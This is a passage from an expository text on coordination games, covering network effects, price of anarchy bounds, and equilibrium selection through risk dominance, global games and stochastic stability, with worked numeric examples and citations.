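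When links have different strengths, even a 2-equilibrium may not exist, and Rahn and Schäfer prove that deciding whether a k-equilibrium exists is NP-complete for any fixed k of 2 or more. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) reports that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists in general games is NP-complete even with two players.

Stability returns if players move only for a large enough gain, perhaps because switching takes effort. Suppose a group moves only if every member more than doubles her payoff. If the members' payoffs totaled P before the move, together they gain more than P. The outsiders lose at most what they were getting from the group, which is no more than P because each link is worth the same to both players. Welfare therefore rises with every such move, so the moves must eventually stop.

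Players who require larger gains before moving can also remain in worse outcomes. If a group moves only when each member would multiply her payoff by more than α, the bound becomes 2α(n − 1)/(k − 1). With 101 players, groups of up to 11 and α = 2, stable outcomes always exist, but the bound rises to 40, from 20 at α = 1. Some games have no outcome that is stable against moves by pairs when α is below about 1.62, so requiring a small gain does not always ensure that a stable outcome exists.

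Taking turns can sometimes replace joint moves. When the links form a tree (a connected network without loops), Rahn and Schäfer let players choose one after another, starting from any player and working outwards. Each player foresees how later players will respond. The result is always a strong equilibrium of the original game, so the ratio is at most 2, even if simultaneous choices could leave everybody with nothing.

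A bound on the loss at stable outcomes does not apply directly when groups keep changing their choices without settling. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2013) gives a general condition that bounds the loss at strong equilibria. For games that meet this condition, the paper also bounds the loss while groups are still revising their choices, but this bound is weaker by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of players.

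## When only neighbours in a network count

In the colour game of the last section, players counted only their neighbours, but many of the worst outcomes arose because players did not all have the same colours to choose from. Counting only neighbours can cause a loss even when everybody has the same options.

Suppose eight people form two groups of four. Everyone knows the other three in their own group, and Carla in the first group also knows David in the second. Each person chooses messaging service Alpha or Beta and gets 1 for every contact on the same service. If Carla's group uses Alpha and David's uses Beta, the split is an equilibrium. Carla has three contacts on Alpha and one on Beta, so switching would reduce her payoff from 3 to 1. David is in the same position, and the other six already match all their contacts. If everyone knew everyone, the split would not be an equilibrium,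 because anyone who switched would gain.

Each of the 13 links is worth 2 in total when it is matched, so welfare is 26 if everyone uses the same service and 24 at the split, a ratio of 1.08. The split is even a strong equilibrium, because joint moves do not help. If Carla's whole group switched to Beta, she would gain 1 but her three friends would gain nothing.

The loss is larger if one service is better. Suppose a contact on Beta is worth 2 and a contact on Alpha is still worth 1. Carla would get 2 by switching to Beta, which is less than the 3 she gets on Alpha. Welfare is 36 at the split and 52 if everyone uses Beta, a ratio of 1.44. Carla switches only if a contact on Beta is worth more than 3, and her friends then follow her.

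### When a cluster can hold out

*Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (Jackson and Storms, 2017) gives the general condition for such a split to last. If a match is worth a on Alpha and b on Beta, a person is willing to use Beta when at least a share q = a/(a + b) of her contacts use it. A group can stay on Beta while everyone else uses Alpha if each member has at least a share q of her contacts inside the group and each outsider has less than that. In the example with two groups of four, David, on the Beta side of the border, has 3/4 of his contacts in the Beta group, and Carla, on the Alpha side, has 1/4 of hers there. The split therefore lasts for any q above 1/4 and up to 3/4.

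On a long line of people, by contrast, a person at the border between two clusters has one contact in each. If Beta is even slightly better, q is below 1/2, so Beta spreads from any two neighbours to the whole line. Morris (2000) shows in *Contagion* that a choice spreads most easily when contact patterns are fairly uniform and the number of people within k steps does not grow exponentially with k.

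When all strategies are equally good, the number of links between players who choose the same strategy is a potential function. An equilibrium is therefore a division of the network in which no player can reduce the number of links between different choices by switching alone. McAlister (2026), in *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs*, calls this a local version of the minimum cut. A division into a given number of groups with the fewest links between them is always an equilibrium, unless one of the groups has only one member.

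It also matters who occupies which place. Suppose each of the six scholars cares about only two friends, and a friend's attendance is worth 1.25 instead of 0.5. If all six attend, each still gets a benefit of 2.5 from company, and total welfare is still 9.6.

| Groups of friends | Who attends at equilibrium | Welfare | Optimum divided by welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 9.3 | 1.03 |
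| 1, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 4.3 | 2.23 |
| 1, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 8.0 | 1.20 |

When the keenest scholars are friends with each other, almost no welfare is lost. In the other arrangement, scholars 2 and 3 attend only if each expects the other to, so there are two equilibria. The worse one achieves less than half of the optimal welfare, even though both networks consist of two separate triangles.

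### Bounds from the payoffs and from the network

Davis, Goldman and colleagues (2011), in *Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks*, start from a two-player game in which matching on strategy i gives each player v_i and failing to match gives nothing. They then place the game on a network. Each player picks one strategy, plays it against every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. If everyone picks the most valuable strategy, the outcome is both optimal and an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. With m strategies, of which the last is the most valuable, the price of anarchy is at most

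v_m (1/v_1 + 1/v_2 + … + 1/v_m).

The proof resembles that of Anshelevich and Sekar's bound. At an equilibrium, a player's payoff u is at least v_i d_i for every strategy i, where d_i is the number of her d neighbours who use it. Dividing by v_i and summing over the strategies gives u(1/v_1 + … + 1/v_m) ≥ d. At the optimum, she gets v_m d.

With Alpha worth 1 and Beta worth 2, the bound is 3. Davis and colleagues reach it on networks with two sides, in which everyone knows all the people on the other side and nobody on their own. Suppose each side has three people, two on Alpha and one on Beta. An Alpha user matches two people for a payoff of 2, a Beta user matches one for a payoff of 2, and nobody gains by switching. Welfare is 12, which is a third of the 36 they would get if all six used Beta and less than the 18 they would get if all six used Alpha.

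This bound holds for every network, but it grows with the number of strategies. If all m strategies are equally good, the bound is m, the same as Anshelevich and Sekar's. *Topological Bounds on the Price of Anarchy of Clustering Games on Networks* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2023) instead uses the network's maximum density, ρ, which is the highest ratio of links to players within any group of players. If every player can choose every strategy, and each pair splits the benefit of matching equally, the price of anarchy for games on that network is exactly 1 + 2ρ.

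In the network of Carla and David, the densest group is the whole network, with 13 links among eight people, so the price of anarchy is 4.25. This ratio is reached when each person has a different favourite service worth 1 to them alone, and a common service is worth 1 to everybody. If each person uses their own favourite, each gets 1. Joining a contact's favourite or moving alone to the common service would also give 1, so nobody gains by switching and this is an equilibrium, with welfare 8. If all eight use the common service, welfare is 8 + 26 = 34.

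The proof starts with the player on each link who has the lower equilibrium payoff. She could switch to her neighbour's strategy and get half the link's benefit, so the full benefit is at most twice her equilibrium payoff. Each player's equilibrium payoff is also at least the standalone value of the strategy she uses at the optimum. Optimal welfare is therefore at most the sum of all equilibrium payoffs plus, for every link, twice the lower of its two players' equilibrium payoffs.

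It remains to show that these lower payoffs add up to at most ρ times the sum of all payoffs. Kleer and Schäfer use linear programming, but there is a more direct proof. For any amount t, the number of links between players who get at least t is at most ρ times the number of such players. Integrating this inequality over t gives the result.

If a network can be drawn on paper without links crossing, its density ρ is below 3, so its price of anarchy is below 7 however many strategies there are. If one player in a pair can take up to ξ times as much of the benefit as the other, the general bound becomes 1 + (1 + ξ)ρ, provided an equilibrium exists.

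This bound assumes that a match between two players is worth the same on every strategy. Otherwise two neighbours can be in equilibrium on a strategy where matching is worth nothing, which makes the price of anarchy infinite. The formula of Davis and colleagues also grows without limit as one of the v_i approaches zero.

### When players have different options

Private options can make the price of anarchy infinite, as the last section explained, but Kleer and Schäfer show that far fewer strategies are enough. The number needed depends on the network's chromatic number, the smallest number of colours that can be assigned to players so that no two neighbours share one. Suppose each player can choose either her assigned colour or one extra colour open to everyone. If all choose their assigned colours, no neighbours match, and again nobody gains by moving to the extra colour alone. One strategy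 more than the chromatic number is therefore enough for an equilibrium with zero welfare. With fewer strategies than the chromatic number, some neighbours must match, so the price of anarchy is finite when all links have equal weight.

If pairs can move together, the price of anarchy is at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any player has. When two neighbours match at the optimum, at least one of them must get at least half their link's benefit at equilibrium, because otherwise both would gain by moving to the strategy they share at the optimum. The proof assigns the link to that player. Nobody is assigned more than Δ links, which gives the bound. With 101 players, the bound for moves by pairs falls from 200 in the last section to 10 if nobody has more than five neighbours.

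Kleer and Schäfer apply these results to random networks with n players. In a sparse network, the average number of neighbours stays fixed as n grows. In a dense network, each pair of players has the same fixed chance of being neighbours, so the average grows with n. The results hold with probability approaching 1 as n grows.

| Setting | Price of anarchy, sparse network | Price of anarchy, dense network |
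|---|---|---|
| Everyone has every option | approaches a constant | can grow in proportion to the number of strategies |
| Options differ, links have equal weight, number of strategies is fixed | infinite if the network is sparse enough | at most a constant |
| Options differ, link weights vary, pairs can move together | grows like ln n / ln ln n | grows in proportion to n |

A denser network can raise the loss or limit it. When every player can choose any strategy, more links create more potential benefit that an equilibrium can miss. In the second row, players have only a few strategies to choose from, so many must share one. In a dense network, many of those players are neighbours, which limits the loss.

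The growth in the last row is slow for sparse networks, since ln n / ln ln n is about 3.6 for a thousand players and 5.3 for a million. If all links have equal weight and players draw their options at random so that any two players have a fixed chance of sharing one, the price of anarchy is at most a constant.

### Weighing a favourite against agreement

Players may also care how much their choices differ. *On Discrete Preferences and Coordination* (Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Oren, 2013) studies discrete preference games, in which each player has a favourite strategy and any two strategies are some distance apart. A player's cost is α times the distance from her favourite to her choice, plus (1 − α) times the total distance from her choice to her neighbours'. Because these are costs, both ratios are inverted.

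The price of anarchy is unbounded. Suppose three friends all prefer A to B, the distance between A and B is 1, and α = 1/2. If all choose B, each has a cost of 1/2 for giving up her favourite. A player who switched to A alone would have a cost of 1/2 for each of two mismatches, so nobody switches. Chierichetti and colleagues compare this to a superstition that everybody professes and nobody believes. If all chose A, the total cost would be 0, so the ratio is infinite even though the loss is only 1.5.

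The three friends could escape by switching together, but one dissenter can prevent that in a larger group. Suppose ten people all know each other, nine prefer A, one prefers B, and α = 0.4. If all choose B, each of the nine has a cost of 0.4. If the nine moved to A together, each would avoid that cost but incur 0.6 for differing from the person who stayed. Everyone choosing B is a strong equilibrium with a total cost of 3.6, compared with 0.4 if everyone chose A.

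The price of stability, however, is at most 2. The potential function differs from total cost only in counting each mismatched link once instead of twice, so total cost is between one and two times the potential. As in the proof for shared network links, the equilibrium with the lowest potential therefore has a total cost at most twice the optimum.

A star-shaped network comes close to this limit. Let α = 0.9, and suppose a central player who prefers B has eight neighbours who prefer A and are connected only to her. The neighbours always choose A, since choosing B would cost each of them 0.9 and a mismatch costs only 0.1. If the central player also chooses A, the total cost is 0.9, all of it hers. She chooses B instead because that lowers her own cost to 0.8, but it also adds a combined cost of 0.8 for her neighbours. The only equilibrium therefore has a total cost of 1.6, which is 1.78 times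 the minimum of 0.9. With more neighbours and α closer to 1, this ratio approaches 2.

With two strategies, the best equilibrium is optimal whenever α is at most 1/2, and also when α is exactly 2/3. Suppose e more of a player's neighbours choose the other strategy than choose her favourite. She prefers her favourite if e is below α/(1 − α), but the total cost is lower with her favourite only if e is below half that number. Her preference can conflict with lowering the total cost only if a whole number lies strictly between these two limits. When α is 2/3, the limits are 1 and 2, and no whole number lies between them. When α is 0.9, the limits are 4.5 and 9, and the number of the central player's neighbours, eight, lies between them.

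With more strategies, the price of stability also depends on the pattern of distances between them. If α is at most 1/2 and the strategies lie along a line, like political positions from left to right, or form a branching hierarchy, the price of stability is still 1. If they form a ring, it can reach 4/3 at α = 1/2, and with other distances it can come arbitrarily close to 2. A good equilibrium may still be hard to find. *Local Aggregation in Preference Games* (2020) reports a proof that finding any equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any search for a local optimum.

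### What local messages can achieve

These bounds don't account for how people learn what others will do. In a large network, a person can talk to her friends, and perhaps their friends, but not to everybody. Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026), in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, ask how well people can coordinate in this way on one of two equally good actions. Each player first sends private messages to people at most r steps away. All players then choose at the same time, and each wants to match her neighbours.

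The paper measures inefficiency as twice the share of linked pairs that fail to match. This measure is 0 if everyone chooses the same action, and 1 on average if everyone tosses a coin. Swapping the names of the two actions must leave the players' strategies unchanged, so each player takes each action with probability 1/2.

Suppose the players stand on a long line, messages travel two steps, and the line is divided into communities of five, with the middle person of each as leader. Each leader tosses a coin to choose an action and tells the other four to take the same one, so everyone within a community matches. One link in five crosses a border, and the two people at its ends fail to match half the time. On average, then, 90% of links match, and inefficiency is 2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/5. If messages travel r steps, communities have 2r + 1 members and inefficiency is 1/(2r + 1), which is less than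 1% when r is 50.

Nobody gains by disobeying her leader. A person inside a community who disobeyed would match neither neighbour. A person at the border knows what her neighbour in the community will do, but the other leader's message is private, so she considers the neighbour across the border equally likely to take either action.

No strategies of this kind can do better than the leader equilibrium on a ring whose length is a large multiple of 2r + 1. Two people 2r + 1 steps apart receive no messages from the same person, so their actions are independent and differ half the time. Whenever they differ, at least one of the 2r + 1 links between them is mismatched. The average chance of a mismatch on a link is therefore at least 1/(2(2r + 1)), and doubling this gives 1/(2r + 1), the inefficiency of the leader equilibrium.

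On a square grid, communities of (r + 1) by (r + 1) people give an inefficiency of 1/(r + 1), which also shrinks as messages travel further, because larger squares have fewer border links relative to the links inside them. Larger communities do not help in a branching tree, where the number of outgoing links grows as fast as the number of members. For example, if everyone has two links to the level below, the first ten levels contain 1,023 people, and 1,024 links lead out of them.

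Hutchcroft and colleagues call a network (ε, r)-amenable if removing at most a share ε of its links can split it into connected communities, each with a member who is at most r steps from everyone else in it. Such a network has a leader equilibrium with inefficiency of at most ε. They also prove a partial converse. If some strategies that treat the actions alike achieve inefficiency I, the network is (√(8I), r)-amenable. So if every such split removes at least a share c of the links, the inefficiency of these strategies is at least c²/8. This bound holds even if the players would obey any instructions, so their incentives are not the obstacle.

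The proof turns good coordination into a cheap cut:

1. A player's action depends only on independent random choices made by people within r steps. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint result among contributors, gives each of those people a share of influence over the action, and the shares add up to 1.
2. If two neighbours fail to match with probability p, the total influence of any set of people differs between them by at most 2√p.
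3. Each player draws a leader at random, with chances equal to these shares. One can link the draws so that two neighbours pick different leaders with probability at most 4√p.
4. Players with the same leader form communities within r steps of that leader. If neighbours usually match, few links run between communities. Since inefficiency is 2p, the share of links to remove is at most 4√p = √(8I).

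The loss that the theorem guarantees can be small. Suppose everybody has three neighbours and the network has no loops short enough to fit inside a community. A connected community of k people then has 3k link ends, of which 2(k − 1) belong to links inside it, so more than a third belong to links that lead out. A leader equilibrium therefore has inefficiency above 1/3, but for other strategies the theorem guarantees only 1/72. It is not known whether other strategies can ever beat the best leader equilibrium. Still, neither bound shrinks as r grows, if the network is large enough to have no such loops.

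A network is amenable if it can be drawn without crossing links and nobody in it has too many neighbours. Sparse random networks in which people average more than one neighbour are not amenable, and neither are many "small-world" models of social networks, in which a few long links connect distant people. So on sparse random networks the price of anarchy can stay below a constant, as Kleer and Schäfer found, even though local messages cannot bring welfare close to the optimum.

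The leader equilibrium depends on private messages. If everyone within r steps can see a leader's message, a player with more neighbours in a neighbouring community may follow that community's leader instead. Hutchcroft and colleagues remove such players from their communities one at a time until nobody left wants to defect. This raises the bound on inefficiency from ε to ε times the largest number of neighbours any player has. The players must also agree in advance on the communities and their leaders. On networks that look the same from every position, they can instead form communities by exchanging random numbers in messages that travel 4r steps. The bound is then ε(1 + log(1/ε)), or about 0.056 when ε is 0.01.

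Every network has two equilibria with no loss, in which everybody ignores the messages and takes the same action. Hutchcroft and colleagues use the symmetry assumption to exclude them, because assuming that players are at one of these equilibria would not explain how they all came to choose it. The lower bound therefore does not apply if a law, an old custom or a focal point favours one action in advance, or if everybody can see the same public signal, such as a national broadcast. It still holds for players with private preferences between the actions, if those preferences are independent and leave each player equally likely to take either action.

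## Predicting which equilibrium players will reach

Predicting which equilibrium players will reach requires a theory of what they expect from one another, or of how they change their choices over time. Neither the price of stability nor the price of anarchy predicts which one they will reach.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player does at least as well there as at any other equilibrium. In the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium where both hunters choose stag, which gives each a payoff of 4 instead of 3. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to pick a single solution for each game and ranked payoff dominance above their other criteria. The usual argument for payoff dominance is that the hunters know they would agree to hunt the stag if they could talk, so they can reach the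 same conclusion without talking.

In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the hunters reason as a group. They describe a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is payoff dominant, but they think many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger. They add that laboratory subjects often fail to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

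Talk is least useful when a player gains from the other's trust. In the game of the two generals, a general who plans to go to war does better if the other keeps the peace. Each general will therefore promise peace whatever he intends, and the other learns little from the promise. A hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the other hunter does, so he has no such reason to lie.

Risk dominance compares what a player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A hunter who leaves both-stag loses 4 − 3 = 1, and one who leaves both-hare loses 3 − 0 = 3, so both-hare is risk dominant. (If the two players' losses differ, the equilibrium with the larger product of losses is risk dominant.) Equivalently, a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare. If a hare were worth less than 2, both risk dominance and payoff dominance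 would favour the stag. In 1995 Harsanyi dropped the priority he and Selten had given to payoff dominance.

Payoff dominance cannot select an equilibrium when players prefer different ones. Risk dominance can, but other reasonable procedures can contradict it. In *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, Dong and Zhang (2026) study players who get nothing unless they all choose the same option. The players start by choosing at random and gradually give more weight to their payoffs. With two players, this process leads to the option whose payoffs have the larger sum of square roots. Suppose option A pays 9 to one player and 1 to the other, and option B pays 3.6 to each. B is risk dominant because the product of its payoffs is larger (12.96 versus 9), but the process leads to A because the sum of the square roots of its payoffs is larger (4 versus 3.79).

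Being "very unsure" about the others has no clear meaning when there are more than two players. Suppose ten players each choose between a safe option that pays 4 and a joint option that pays 12 if at least seven players choose it and 0 otherwise. The only equilibria are everyone choosing the joint option and everyone choosing the safe one.

Harsanyi and Selten's rule starts with a player who believes that the other nine will all act alike. She joins if she thinks the chance that they join is above 1/3. An outsider who considers every such belief equally likely therefore expects each player to join with probability 2/3. If the nine others join independently with that probability, at least six of them join 65% of the time. The joint option is then worth 7.80, more than the 4 from the safe option, so joining is risk dominant. Güth and Kalkofen proposed a rule that instead gives each of the others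 a probability of 1/2 of joining. The chance that at least six join is then only 25%, and the joint option is worth 3.05, so this rule selects the safe option. Van Damme and Carlsson show that these rules agree for two players but generally differ for more.

### Slight uncertainty about payoffs

One can also derive the players' beliefs from what they know. In a global game, players are unsure of the payoffs, and each observes them privately with a small error. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) prove that, in games with two players and two strategies, rational players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero. Their work on stag hunts extends the method to larger groups.

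Suppose the safe payoff is equally likely to be any value from well below 0 to well above 12, and each of the ten players has a private estimate of it with a small, independent error.

A player whose estimate is above 12 chooses safety, because the joint option never pays more than 12. A player whose estimate is almost exactly 12 can expect the others to join only if their estimates are below 12, and so below hers. She can't tell from her estimate whether her error is high or low compared with theirs, so she is equally likely to have the lowest estimate of the ten, the second lowest, and so on. If she joins along with everyone whose estimate is lower, the number of joiners is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. The joint option pays 12 in four of these ten cases, so she expects at most 4.8 from it and chooses safety too.

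The others can work this out, so players with estimates slightly below 12 also choose safety, then players with slightly lower estimates, and so on down to 4.8. A similar argument works upward from 0. A player whose estimate is below 0 joins whatever the others do, so a player just above 0 expects at least 4.8 from joining and also joins, and so on up to 4.8. Players therefore join if their estimates are below 4.8 and choose safety if they are above it. If the safe option really pays 4 and every error is smaller than 0.8, all ten join.

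In general, players choose the joint option if the average of f(1), f(2), …, f(n) is above the safe payoff. In the two-player stag hunt, this average is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, which is less than the safe payoff of 3, so they hunt hares. If the payoff from the alternative also depends on how many players choose it, they choose the option with the higher average.

The potential function ranks the unanimous outcomes in the same way. When everyone joins, the potential is f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n), or n times the average. When everyone chooses the safe option, it is n times the safe payoff. In the ten-player game, the two potentials are 48 and 40.

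Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show that players can make the right choice without following the whole chain of reasoning. In a game with very many players, each player can estimate the payoffs, assume that every share of joiners from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and choose the best action on that basis. This assumption is usually wrong for players whose estimates are far from the cutoff, but they still make the right choice.

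The selected equilibrium can be inefficient. The ten players would be better off joining whenever the safe payoff is below 12, but they join only when it is below 4.8. If the safe option pays 5, they get 5 each instead of 12. The price of anarchy can overstate the loss, because it grows without limit as the safe payoff approaches 0, even though the players then join and lose nothing. Under the average rule, the ratio of optimal to actual welfare never exceeds 12/4.8 = 2.5. If the benefit rises in a straight line from f(1) = 0, the average is half of f(n), so the ratio never exceeds 2.

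The ten households choosing whether to get a telephone are exactly at the boundary, because the average of 2k − 11 for k from one to ten is 0, the same as the payoff from staying out. If a line cost slightly less than 10, they would all connect. If it cost slightly more, none would, even though the full network would be worth having at any cost below 19.

The prediction can also change with the size of the group, even when the required share of joiners stays the same. If seventy of a hundred players must join, the joint option succeeds in only 31 of the 100 equally likely cases. Its average payoff falls to 3.72, so the players choose the safe option.

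### What the average rule depends on

The argument requires players to be unsure about something that affects them all. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this with separate, independent disturbances. Suppose it takes all ten hunters to catch a stag, and a share of it is worth 1. A hunter who gives up saves effort worth 0.9. Each hunter also has a separate 1% chance of seeing a hare worth more than her share of the stag. If every hunter who sees no hare stays, the chance that a hunter's nine companions all stay is 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. Her expected payoff from staying is therefore more than the 0.9 she would save by giving up, so staying is an equilibrium. If the hunters were instead slightly unsure about a value of giving up that was the same for all of them, they would stay only if it were below 1/10, the average payoff from staying.

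Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that small errors also lead to a unique outcome in games with many players and strategies, if each player's incentive to choose a higher strategy rises when others choose higher strategies. But the outcome can depend on the exact form of the errors.

Uncertainty about the number of players can have the same effect as uncertainty about payoffs. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) gives the example of a platform for practising a foreign language. One in seven potential users always subscribes, one in seven never does, and the remaining five in seven are undecided. Staying out is worth 0.6, and subscribing is worth 1 if at least one other person subscribes and 0 otherwise. The number of potential users is random. If everybody knows the expected number and it is between about 1.07 and 6.41, the undecided users may all subscribe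 or all stay out.

If each person has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the expected group size, the undecided users subscribe when that size is above about 2. If a subscriber needs two others, the cutoff rises to about 4.44. A larger expected group makes joining more attractive because the number of subscribers needed is fixed, whereas in the case of seventy joiners out of a hundred, the number needed rose with the size of the group.

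### Occasional mistakes

Players may just do what has worked against recent play, with an occasional mistake, rather than reason about one another's estimates. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population of such players. In a related model that Peyton Young published the same year, players respond to a sample of past choices. When mistakes are rare, the population spends almost all its time at the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave.

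Suppose members of a large population meet at random in pairs to play the stag hunt, and hunting the stag is best only if more than three quarters of the others do so. About a quarter of the population must then make a mistake at the same time to upset the stag equilibrium, but about three quarters must do so to upset the hare equilibrium. So in the long run players hunt hares, the risk-dominant choice.

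In the ten-player game, the turning point is six joiners. At that point, a player on the safe option would gain by joining and a player on the joint option would gain by leaving, so the result depends on who reconsiders first. It takes six mistakes to reach this point if everyone starts on the safe option, but only four if everyone starts on the joint option. Counting mistakes therefore favours the safe option, although the average favours joining.

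The payoffs of 4 and 12 do not affect this count. If the joint option had a payoff of 12,000, it would still take six mistakes to leave the safe option and four to leave the joint option. This is hard to believe, and it follows from assuming that players make every mistake with the same probability, however much payoff they lose.

Under the logit rule, players make a mistake less often when it loses them more. One randomly chosen player revises at a time, and the odds of choosing one option over another are e^(βd), where d is the difference in payoff and β measures how closely players follow their payoffs. A player who leaves safety too early loses 4, so the losses from the six mistakes total 24. A player who leaves the joint option while at least seven are on it loses 8, so the losses from the four mistakes total 32, and the joint option is now harder to leave.

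These amounts are how far the potential Φ falls to reach 16, its value with six joiners, from 40 when everyone plays safe and from 48 when everyone joins. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) explain in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* that the long-run probability of an outcome under the logit rule is proportional to e^(βΦ). With β = 1, all ten players choosing the joint option is about 3,000 times (e^8) as likely as all ten choosing the safe one.

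In each row of this table, the option with the larger number wins.

| Basis of comparison in the ten-player game | Joint option | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff when everyone chooses it | 12 | 4 |
| Expected payoff if each other player joins with probability 2/3 | 7.80 | 4 |
| Expected payoff if each other player joins with probability 1/2 | 3.05 | 4 |
| Expected payoff if every number of joiners is equally likely | 4.8 | 4 |
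| Number of mistakes needed to leave | 4 | 6 |
| Total cost of those mistakes | 32 | 24 |

Which equilibrium players reach also depends on how they learn from others. In Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), players copy the strategy with the highest payoff instead of working out a best response. When pairs meet at random to hunt, two players who choose stag by mistake may meet. They get 4 each while everyone else gets 3, so others copy them, and two mistakes can be enough to leave the hare equilibrium. Copying would not help the ten players, because nobody gains from the joint option until seven have chosen it.

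Counting mistakes may not produce a single prediction either. *Multiple Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games* (Maruta and Okada, 2006) applies Young's model to groups choosing between two policies, each of which gives its supporters a payoff only if at least m of the n players support it. If m is greater than (n + 3)/2, there are payoffs for which both policies persist in the long run, even if everyone prefers the same one. With ten players, this can happen once the threshold is seven. If five players support each policy, one player switching would give a policy only six supporters, so players who respond to this split have no reason to choose one policy over the other.

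### How long it takes, and how networks change it

A group can take a very long time to reach the equilibrium predicted for the long run. Suppose each of the ten players makes a mistake with probability 1% in each round, and between rounds they revise their choices one at a time, in random order, until nobody wants to change. A group on the joint option then stays there for about 800,000 rounds on average, and a group on the safe option for about 12 billion. If they choose once a day, the joint option lasts more than 2,000 years on average, even though counting mistakes favours the safe option.

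Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that change can be much faster when people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose 1,000 hunters stand in a ring and each plays the stag hunt with the two people next to her. Because hares are risk dominant, two adjacent hunters who switch to them by mistake will convert the whole ring, just as Beta spread along a line of people. If each hunter has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each round, such a pair appears about once every ten rounds. If each hunter played against all the others instead, 250 of them would have to make a mistake in the same round, and the probability of that is less than one in 10²⁵⁰.

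Morris proved in *Contagion* that a strategy can spread this way from a finite group to everybody in an infinite network only if players are willing to use it when no more than half their neighbours do. So in a stag hunt between neighbours, the payoff-dominant choice can spread this way only if it is also risk dominant. Even a risk-dominant choice can stop at a close-knit cluster, as Beta did at Carla's group of friends.

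More links can also make coordination more reliable when mistakes stay common. Wang and colleagues model players who follow the logit rule and add up their payoffs over their neighbours. Suppose the risky choice yields 3/4 for each neighbour who also makes it and loses 1/4 for each who doesn't, and β = 2. In the long run, four players in a ring all make the risky choice 76% of the time. Linking all four to one another raises this to 95%, because a player who deviates by mistake now loses a match with three neighbours instead of two. Wang and colleagues prove that this probability rises with the number of neighbours when everyone has the same number.

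Networks have a different effect when players must learn whether coordination is worthwhile. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies a risky action that benefits a player only if conditions are good and all of the player's neighbours take it too. Each player sees the private evidence of everyone within r steps in the network. As r grows, each becomes almost certain whether conditions are good. Yet if the players form a long line and the loss from a failed attempt is large enough, nobody takes the risky action, however large r is.

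Coordination is difficult on a line because each player's neighbour sees one piece of evidence that she cannot see. If the neighbour is close to giving up, that piece may decide whether he does, and the same doubt passes from neighbour to neighbour along the line. On a square grid, a neighbour sees 2r + 1 pieces of evidence that the player cannot see. When r is large, she can predict fairly well what share of them will be favourable, so coordination becomes possible. The grid therefore does better than the line here, whereas Hutchcroft and colleagues found the reverse for pure matching.

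### Public information and history

The average rule also depends on what players know in common. Suppose everyone knows that the safe option in the ten-player game pays between 1 and 10. Then no private estimate makes either choice best regardless of what others do, so neither chain of reasoning can start. Everyone joining, whatever their estimates, is an equilibrium because each player gets 12, and the safe option pays at most 10. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium because a lone joiner gets 0, and the safe option pays at least 1. Small errors in players' private estimates therefore no longer single out one equilibrium.

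Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, note that a unique prediction depends on how precise private signals are compared with public ones, and that public signals such as market prices can bring back multiple equilibria. The average rule is therefore hard to apply to a real market without knowing what information all its participants can see.

More similar private information can have a comparable effect. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) discusses the suggestion that shared information on Twitter helped cause the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. In its example, each of two depositors receives good, middling or bad news about a bank. Whatever the other does, a depositor does best to stay after good news and to run after bad news. A depositor with middling news runs only if she thinks the other is likely enough to run.

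Greater correlation between the depositors' news does not always make a run easier to sustain, because it can rise in a way that makes a depositor with middling news think the other is more likely to have good news and stay. Basak and colleagues therefore use a stricter test of similarity. Whatever news a player receives, another player must become more likely to have received the same news and less likely to have received any given different news. They prove that, in a broad class of coordination games with two choices, making information more similar in this sense never removes an equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy, and may add new ones. Whether this helps or harms the depositors depends on which equilibrium they reach.

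Past choices are public information too. Suppose the safe option paid 6 last year and none of the ten players joined. Everyone can infer that it paid more than about 4.8. If they also all know that the payoff cannot fall by more than 3 in a year, they know it is still well above 0. Nobody joining is then an equilibrium, even if the payoff has fallen to 4 and the average favours joining. Each player saw the others stay out last year and has no reason to be the first to join.

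## Checking the predictions in experiments

In a laboratory, experimenters choose the payoffs, so they know which equilibrium is best and can watch whether a group reaches it. They can also give a group a bad start and see whether it recovers.

### Stag hunts between strangers

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled data on 970 people from eight earlier stag hunt experiments, then ran a new one. In the earlier experiments, players could not talk beforehand and did not keep the same partner throughout.

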